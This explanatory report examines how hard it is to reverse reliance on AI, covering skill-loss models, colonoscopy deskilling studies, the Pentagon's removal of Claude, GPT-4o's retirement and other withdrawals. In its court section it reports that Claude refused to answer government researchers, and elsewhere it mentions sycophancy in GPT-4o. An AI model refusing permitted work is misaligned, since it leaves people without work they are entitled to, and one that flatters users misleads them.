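People reconsider how they work about once per unit of time. Each looks at a randomly chosen peer and, if that peer works the other way, copies them with this probability:

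P = 0.5 + 0.4 × (value of the peer's work − value of one's own)

People are more likely to copy someone who is doing better, though they sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. They don't consider what their own work would be worth after the switch. An AI user who copies an expert starts with whatever skill they have left.

### Why returning is harder than adopting

If nobody ever lost skill, work done alone would always be worth 1. People would adopt AI when b was above 1 and give it up when b fell below 1.

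Skill loss changes the point at which people return to working without AI, but not the point at which they adopt it. A population that has never used AI still consists of experts, so AI use spreads only if b is above 1. But suppose b is 0.6, everyone already relies on AI, and nobody has any skill left. If one person starts working without AI, their work is worth almost nothing at first. When they reconsider, they have a 74% chance of going back to AI, while a peer who looks at them has only a 26% chance of joining them. They would need nearly five weeks of practice to reach a skill of 0.6, and only about 6% of people in their position keep practicing that long.

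Working alone spreads only if each person who tries it wins over more than one other person before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens when the person's average skill during that time is higher than b. In the main example, this requires b to be below 0.32.

When b is between 0.32 and 1, both states are stable. If b is 0.6, for example, a population of experts stays expert and everyone's work is worth 1, while a population that relies on AI stays reliant and everyone's work is worth 0.6. As in Arthur's model, the outcome depends on history, but here people are stuck because they have lost their skills.

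### Relearning and forgetting

Whether a population that relies on AI can return to working alone depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold for returning rises from 0.32 to 0.49, because those who try working alone become worth copying sooner. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this threshold, because a population that relies on AI for long enough loses all its skill however fast it forgets, and anyone who tries to return starts from zero.

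How fast people forget skills matters while some people use AI and others don't. With b at 0.6, a population tips into full reliance once about 59% of people use AI, provided their skills have had time to adjust to how they work. The tipping point rises to 71% if people forget half as fast and falls to 48% if they forget twice as fast. Handing a skill over to AI is therefore most dangerous when people lose it quickly and regain it slowly.

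The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. When most of those who worked alone were skilled, the population gave up AI, but when the AI users held most of the skill, everyone ended up relying on AI. The skill of someone working alone had about three times as much influence on the outcome as an AI user's, because an AI user's skill keeps fading until they go back to working alone. These populations would look the same in a survey that measured only adoption and average skill.

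### A temporary advantage

A short period in which AI is unusually good value can have a lasting effect. To study this, Lambiotte has people who reconsider how they work choose between the two ways of working at random 2% of the time, because a population without AI users would otherwise have no AI users to copy. This random switching narrows the range in which both states are stable to 0.48–0.82.

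Each simulated population starts with few AI users and b at 0.6. Then b rises to 1.2 for a while, perhaps because a supplier cuts its price, as when American agencies were sold chatbots for a dollar, and falls back to 0.6. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each duration of the rise. When the rise lasted 15 time units, every population went back to working mostly alone. When it lasted 16, 30% of the populations still relied on AI afterward, and at 17 or more, all of them did. If people reconsider whether to use AI once a week, about 16 weeks of good value is enough to leave them reliant for years.

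The length needed is about 37 weeks if skills fade at a quarter of the original speed, and 11 if they fade at four times that speed. It also rises to around 24 weeks when random switching is rarer, because AI use then takes longer to spread.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so the values 0.32 and 16 weeks illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions for any real profession. The existence of two stable states is more robust than these numbers. The model still has both, for example, if people copy only peers who are doing better than they are.

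The most questionable assumption is that nobody plans ahead. With b at 0.6, after about five weeks of practising without AI, a person would do better than with it, and after about eleven weeks they would have made up for all the poor work in between. Anyone willing to look three months ahead would therefore stop relying on AI, even if nobody else did.

The trap is more believable where relearning is slow. If relearning took ten times as long, a person would need about two years to break even, and the threshold for returning would fall to about 0.04. Many employers would not accept two years of poor work, even from someone willing to try.

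In the model, a person's own skill also adds nothing to their work with AI. In many jobs it does add something, because an expert can catch the AI's mistakes. Lambiotte tested the effect of this in a version of the model where both states were stable across a range of b values 0.24 wide. The range shrank to 0.14 when full skill added 0.2 to the value of AI-assisted work, and to 0.05 when it added 0.4. Lock-in through lost skill is therefore most likely where people accept the AI's work without correcting it.

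Some of the model's assumptions make it look too easy to return to working without AI. Everyone in the model can relearn at the same speed even after no experts are left, whereas a real beginner may need a teacher. No one in the model retires either, so it leaves out newcomers who start their careers with AI and have no old skill to recover.

Finally, AI may keep getting better. If b stays above 1, people do better with AI than any expert does alone, and the loss of skill causes trouble only when the AI fails or someone withdraws it. The trap applies to tasks that AI does worse than a practised person but better than an unpractised one.

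### Why more varied AI output could make returning harder

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presented a similar, independently developed model a month before Lambiotte's. In both models, people copy successful peers and lose skill when they use AI. But in the earlier model, AI-assisted work, such as a short story or an advertisement, also loses value as more people use AI, because the results resemble one another.

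This loss of value gives people a reason to stop using AI once nearly everyone has adopted it. That reason would be weaker if AI produced more varied work. In the main comparison, Frigerio and colleagues cut the penalty for similarity at full adoption from 0.25 to 0.10. The point at which people return to working alone fell from 0.79 to 0.65, so AI had to become much worse before they gave it up. The point at which they adopt AI barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95, because AI-assisted work is still distinctive when few people use AI.

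The calculation by Frigerio and colleagues suggests that a developer who made AI output less monotonous would fix a common complaint but could also make reliance on AI harder to reverse. They don't conclude that AI output should be monotonous. Their calculation holds everything else fixed, and in practice more varied output might also be better.

The model by Frigerio and colleagues also contains a trade-off over how often people switch between working alone and using AI. When they switch often, everyone keeps a middling level of skill, and the population gets stuck relying on AI more easily. When people stick to one way of working for months, those who work alone remain good at it, which makes it easier for others to return to working alone. But the population may then divide into experts and people who can do little without AI. Earlier research that the paper cites suggests that an unpractised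 mental skill loses half its strength in weeks to months, so either pattern is plausible.

### The Polish endoscopists

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks suspected growths on the screen. After introducing the AI, the clinics used it on some dates and not on others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

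The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

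When the AI was on during the later period, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 examinations. If AI caused the whole change, these three rates look like Lambiotte's trap. Doctors with AI did worse than they had done alone before, but better than they now did alone, so a doctor comparing the two options then would have chosen AI. However, the gap between 25.3% and the original 28.4% could easily be due to chance.

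The rates also fit a simpler explanation, in which something else lowered detection both with and without AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was also largest at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

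Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. Doctors could probably break a habit of waiting for the AI's marks faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

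In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation. Doctors with reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials to test whether the effect is real.

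If detection is a fair measure of skill, the Polish doctors kept about 79% of theirs. If skill stopped falling there, the range in which both states are stable in the models would be only about a fifth as wide as when skill falls to zero. Three months is too short to know where the decline would stop.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study, which it treats as an early signal.

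### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

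| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its level before AI. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before AI, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A modest loss of skill therefore remains possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds, looks unlikely.

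The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work by doctors who still had AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the Polish study could disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, relearning is fast and reliance on this kind of AI is easy to reverse. But they did not test the doctors without AI during the second phase, so they did not observe whether the doctors lost skill and then recovered it.

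The experienced Norwegians may also have been at little risk of losing skill. AI did not improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked the software. If they ignored its marks on the screen, they kept practising. For the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, because the average examination in the third phase took place 17 months after the average one in the first. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the third phase.

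Other studies of colonoscopy are no more alarming. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

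### Practice without AI

Evidence from other tasks is mixed, but it suggests that the design of the AI affects how well people keep or gain skills. Frigerio and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI helped people with mathematics and reading but could leave them worse at the same kind of task once the AI was taken away. In another set of experiments, people learned more when the AI explained the problem and left the decision to them than when it recommended an answer. These experiments were short, and Frigerio and colleagues caution that they don't show lasting loss.

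The models suggest that training and tool design help in different ways. In Lambiotte's model, training people who want to return helps them relearn faster, which raises the threshold for returning. A tool that keeps its users thinking slows forgetting, which doesn't change the threshold but means that a temporary advantage has to last longer before it traps anyone. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, a tool that preserves enough of its users' skill removes the trap.

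Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and to record doctors' results with and without it separately. Recording the results separately would take few resources and would show whether doctors are losing skill. Regular practice without AI may not be enough on its own, because the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate in those examinations fell.

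## How hard has it been to replace or withdraw an AI system?

On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months. Military staff were using Claude every day, and contractors had built software around it, so its removal is a test of how hard it is to leave an AI supplier. The case is unusually well documented, but nearly everyone who has described it has something to gain from their version.

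### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

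In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

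The Pentagon held that the government, not a contractor, decides which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lawful use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

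If the law already bars both uses, as Michael said, then Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little. They would have mattered where the law was unclear or if it changed, and the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time. But the limits were also weaker than they might seem from the dispute, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

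On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its contracts, and the Pentagon had previously reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential.

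Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and set a six-month period for handing its work to another provider (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland, *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*). The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude during a war. The following week it announced that it had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, "effective immediately" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

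### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but objected to the punishment that accompanied its choice. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law Hegseth used was meant to counter covert sabotage, and she saw no evidence of any. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, and officials had since retreated from the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the Pentagon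 was running it. A law firm's summary on Mondaq adds that the day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

The other challenge went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

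The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person". The majority therefore held that the Pentagon didn't need to show hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

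Part of the evidence for that fear was thin. The majority relied on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin had also considered that incident and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. That would be true of every company that sells the Pentagon an AI model.

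Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the Act as requiring malicious intent, as the other law does, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for what it had said, while the appeals majority concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts but can't stop its contractors from using it for other work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as in force.

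On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

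### Seven months to remove Claude

The litigation did not stop the removal, because the appeals court never suspended the designation it was reviewing. The hardest part of the removal was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. They then passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Palantir had also built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software, according to a source in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

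Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. In a Reuters report published by Military Times and based largely on anonymous interviews, an IT contractor said that career staff hated the move because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for questions they used to put to Claude. Developers faced losing agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some people "slow-rolled" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting a settlement before the deadline.

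Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon missed Hegseth's original six-month deadline, which fell in late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The process took a little over seven months, which was more than five weeks past Hegseth's deadline but much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested.

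Saunders may have been right about ordinary certification. The Pentagon decides which systems may handle its secrets, so it can speed up the process, while a hospital that needs someone else's approval can't. It also had a head start, because xAI's model was approved for classified use in the same week as the ban. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), so much of the work must have happened over the summer.

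Private contractors had less to replace, and some moved faster. Within days of the ban, an investor in defence start-ups said ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. But he didn't say how long it would take them to finish.

### Was it as painless as Palantir claims?

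The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes a less orderly withdrawal than the Pentagon does. Several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. One said staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its powerful Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

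Use of Claude in the last days of September would fit Michael's schedule, which had 10% of the work still to move. The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael had said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", while the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and used for intelligence analysis through it. The sources may have been describing earlier months, or Palantir may have switched the main system while some analysts kept an older workflow. One side may also have been wrong.

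Six days after the Pentagon's statement, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that the replacements came from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar may mean that no military operation failed because of the change, which could be true even if analysts lost weeks rebuilding their tools.

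Sankar has an obvious interest in saying this. Palantir sells Maven, and he said that customers' ability to switch models was driving the company's growth. Michael ran the failed negotiations and wrote the memorandum behind the designation, so he would look bad if the military turned out to need Claude. He said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. The contractor who spoke to Reuters said that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor works with people who chose Claude and had to remove it, and may have been equally partial.

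Anthropic has said the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, a claim that helps its case in court. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has confirmed the figure. It also reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so the loss evidently did little to deter investors.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, has less at stake than most of these people. She told the BBC that the time the Pentagon took showed such systems were "not just plug and play", and that removing them could be painful once they were integrated. Her reading seems the fairest. The Pentagon lost agents, annoyed its staff and had to rebuild software, but it was willing to accept this in order to switch, so it was not locked in to Anthropic.

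Few organisations would remove a tool their staff liked during a busy period because of a disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon was also an unusual customer, because it had a president who insisted on the removal and other suppliers who wanted the business. A regional hospital with the same integration problem and neither advantage might well have kept the tool.

### The Pentagon kept its reliance on AI

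The Pentagon replaced one company's AI with AI from several others. It never proposed doing the work without AI, although a few offices went back to Excel while they waited.

The Pentagon's reliance on AI seems to have grown during the dispute. In March, while Maven was still using Claude, the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). By the summer, the Pentagon was training sailors to build their own AI agents. An official told Vincent that staff had to put a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

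Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from about 4,000 hours of work to four. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and Sankar has a commercial reason to exaggerate. But even if the true saving were a hundredth as large, going back to planning without AI would take the Pentagon ten times as many hours, a much greater burden than finding another supplier was.

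Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute. With several in use, the Pentagon should find it easier to change suppliers next time.

The break with Anthropic may not last. During the phase-out, officials and contractors debated whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, removed Anthropic from its lists after Trump's order. But by late August the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos, including in defensive cybersecurity, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's comments about the company in late summer prompted a senior Pentagon official to reaffirm the blacklist. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, describes the administration as not entirely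 aligned.

### GPT-4o

Unlike the Pentagon, which was a customer that chose to leave, many GPT-4o users wanted to keep the model when its supplier withdrew it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. It expected people to be pleased with a more capable model, but many were furious. Some had built routines around the older model's way of writing, and others described it as a friend or companion and were grieving for it.

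Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within the week. He also promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it. At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates demand, because most people use ChatGPT for free and could not choose GPT-4o. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

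The users had delayed the withdrawal by about six months. They could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they had no copy of the model to run, and no competitor could sell them the same one. Their attachment to a particular model has no parallel in the Pentagon case. An analyst who loses Claude can do the same job with another good model, whereas someone who misses GPT-4o's personality may find that a better model doesn't help. Even so, people could still use AI after the withdrawal, and OpenAI offered them newer models in the same app.

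### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Some firms have reversed a decision to replace staff with AI. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its customer service assistant, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of customers' chats after a month and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fifteen months later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, at first in a pilot, so that customers could always speak to a human.

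Nobody outside Klarna forced the change. The company never switched the assistant off, though newspapers often describe the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change. These are Klarna's own estimates, and it likes to advertise its use of AI. If they are roughly right, Klarna added some people while relying more and more on the assistant.

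A union forced the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to reverse job cuts it had announced after introducing an AI voice bot. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs, claiming that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, and offered the staff their roles back.

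Restoring the jobs quickly helped, because the 45 people still knew the work and the bank did not have to recruit and train new staff. However, the bank did not announce that it was removing the bot.

Both cases became well known because a company publicly embarrassed itself, so they are weak evidence of how often firms change their minds. Firms seldom announce that they have stopped paying for an AI tool, or that they regret job cuts they have done nothing to reverse.

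### Facial recognition

A government can also withdraw an AI system by law. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, which compares a face in a picture with a database of known faces. The police had made little use of the software by then, so the ban had few established routines to undo and was closer to refusing adoption than to reversing it. It came at the early stage when, as Collingridge argued, a technology is easier to control.

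New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in July 2022. Violent crime had risen, and the police and the mayor wanted the technology back. The city council let officers request searches when investigating violent crime, subject to approval and record-keeping. The ban was loosened because those who wanted the technology could point to murders, while the harms that had justified the ban, such as wrongful arrests, were harder for voters to see.

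In 2025 the Washington Post reported that for about two years New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned the faces of people in the street. This went beyond even the looser rules, which allowed searches for particular suspects but not continuous scanning. The police superintendent paused the alerts that spring, shortly before the story appeared.

San Francisco kept its ban, but the Post had reported a year earlier that the city's police had asked other forces to run searches for them several times. A city can stop its own officers from operating a system, but it has much less power over a neighboring county's police or a private group with cameras and a list of wanted faces. An officer who wants a search done needs only one of them to agree.

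## Does adoption shape which AI systems are developed next?

When the Pentagon removed Claude, it moved to other large language models because those were what the laboratories were selling. Customers can choose only among the kinds of AI that already exist. But their choices may influence what laboratories build next, so an early preference for one kind of AI could limit what later customers can adopt.

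### Money, customers, ratings and data centres

Customers influence development partly by paying for it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites research showing that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continues, the cost will pass a billion dollars by 2027. To keep up, a laboratory needs either many customers or investors willing to wait a long time for a return.

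OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres. That was 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware.

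These sums affect the amount of AI that companies build more than the kind. OpenAI can spend the money from a hospital's subscription on better medical notes or on products hospitals don't want. The four companies' planned spending is about ten times OpenAI's reported revenue. They can pay for part of it with money from older businesses, such as search advertising and online shopping, because they expect more AI customers later. The adoption that companies expect may therefore matter as much as adoption so far.

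Large groups of customers more clearly influence what gets developed, because they make it worthwhile to develop a product for them. For example, Epic revised its AI scribe with the clinicians who used it, and the Pentagon had its own version of Claude. Smaller or poorer groups may wait longer, like the less wealthy hospital departments that Kim and colleagues described.

Users also influence how a model behaves. They can rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company uses these ratings to train its models. People who stopped using the chatbot, or never started, have no such influence.

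Data centres may affect development long after a company has paid for them. An owner who already has the chips usually loses less by renting them out cheaply than by leaving them idle, so it has a reason to look for more uses for them. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that demand for data-centre capacity will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, and that AI will account for around 70% of it.

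This pressure favours AI that needs a lot of computing. It probably has less effect on what the AI is used for, since the same chips can run a model that drafts a doctor's notes or one that replaces a call centre. Chips also go out of date sooner than buildings and power lines, so owners regularly get a chance to buy different ones.

### Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change

Economists have a more exact account of how markets influence what inventors work on. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, explains the direction of research by what inventors can earn from it. Suppose some machines are useful only to graduates and others only to workers without a degree. An inventor who is deciding which kind to design compares their values:

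V_Z / V_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

- **V_Z and V_L** are the values of a new machine for graduates and for other workers. Each is the total profit the inventor expects over time, with later profits counting for less.
- **p_Z and p_L** are the prices of the goods that each group produces with its machines.
- **Z and L** are the numbers of workers in each group, which determine the size of the market for each kind of machine.
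- **β** is labour's share of the income from producing these goods, a number between 0 and 1. Because 1/β is greater than 1, a 10% rise in the relative price raises the relative value of the machine by more than 10%.

Acemoglu calls the influence of prices the price effect and the influence of numbers the market size effect. The two effects often oppose each other. Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of graduates doubles relative to other workers. Graduates now produce more, so the relative price of their goods falls. If it falls by 20%, machines for graduates become 28% more valuable relative to machines for other workers (0.8² × 2 = 1.28), and inventors work more on machines for graduates. If it falls by 40%, those machines become 28% less valuable (0.6² × 2 = 0.72).

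The market size effect is stronger if employers can easily replace one kind of worker with the other. Specifically, the elasticity of substitution must be above 1, which means that when graduates' relative wage rises by 1%, employers reduce the number of graduates relative to other workers by more than 1%.

By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory may prefer to build tools for programmers rather than for care workers if programmers' work sells for a much higher price, even if there are more care workers.

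However, Z and L count everyone who could use a machine, whether or not they have adopted one, so early adoption has no influence of its own in this formula. It would have a lasting effect if companies' research for early customers made it more profitable to continue in the same direction.

### Combustion engines and electric cars

There is good evidence that this happens with cars. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied the patents of 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted only inventions whose owners had sought patents in Europe, Japan and the United States, which left out the least valuable ones. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

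The table shows roughly how many more or fewer patents a firm applied for when each factor was 10% higher. The estimates account for lasting differences between firms.

| 10% increase in | New clean patents | New dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price, including tax | +10% | −6% |
| Firm's own past clean patents | +3.1% | no clear change |
| Firm's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents | +2.7% | −0.9% |
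| Other firms' dirty patents | −1.7% | +1.5% |

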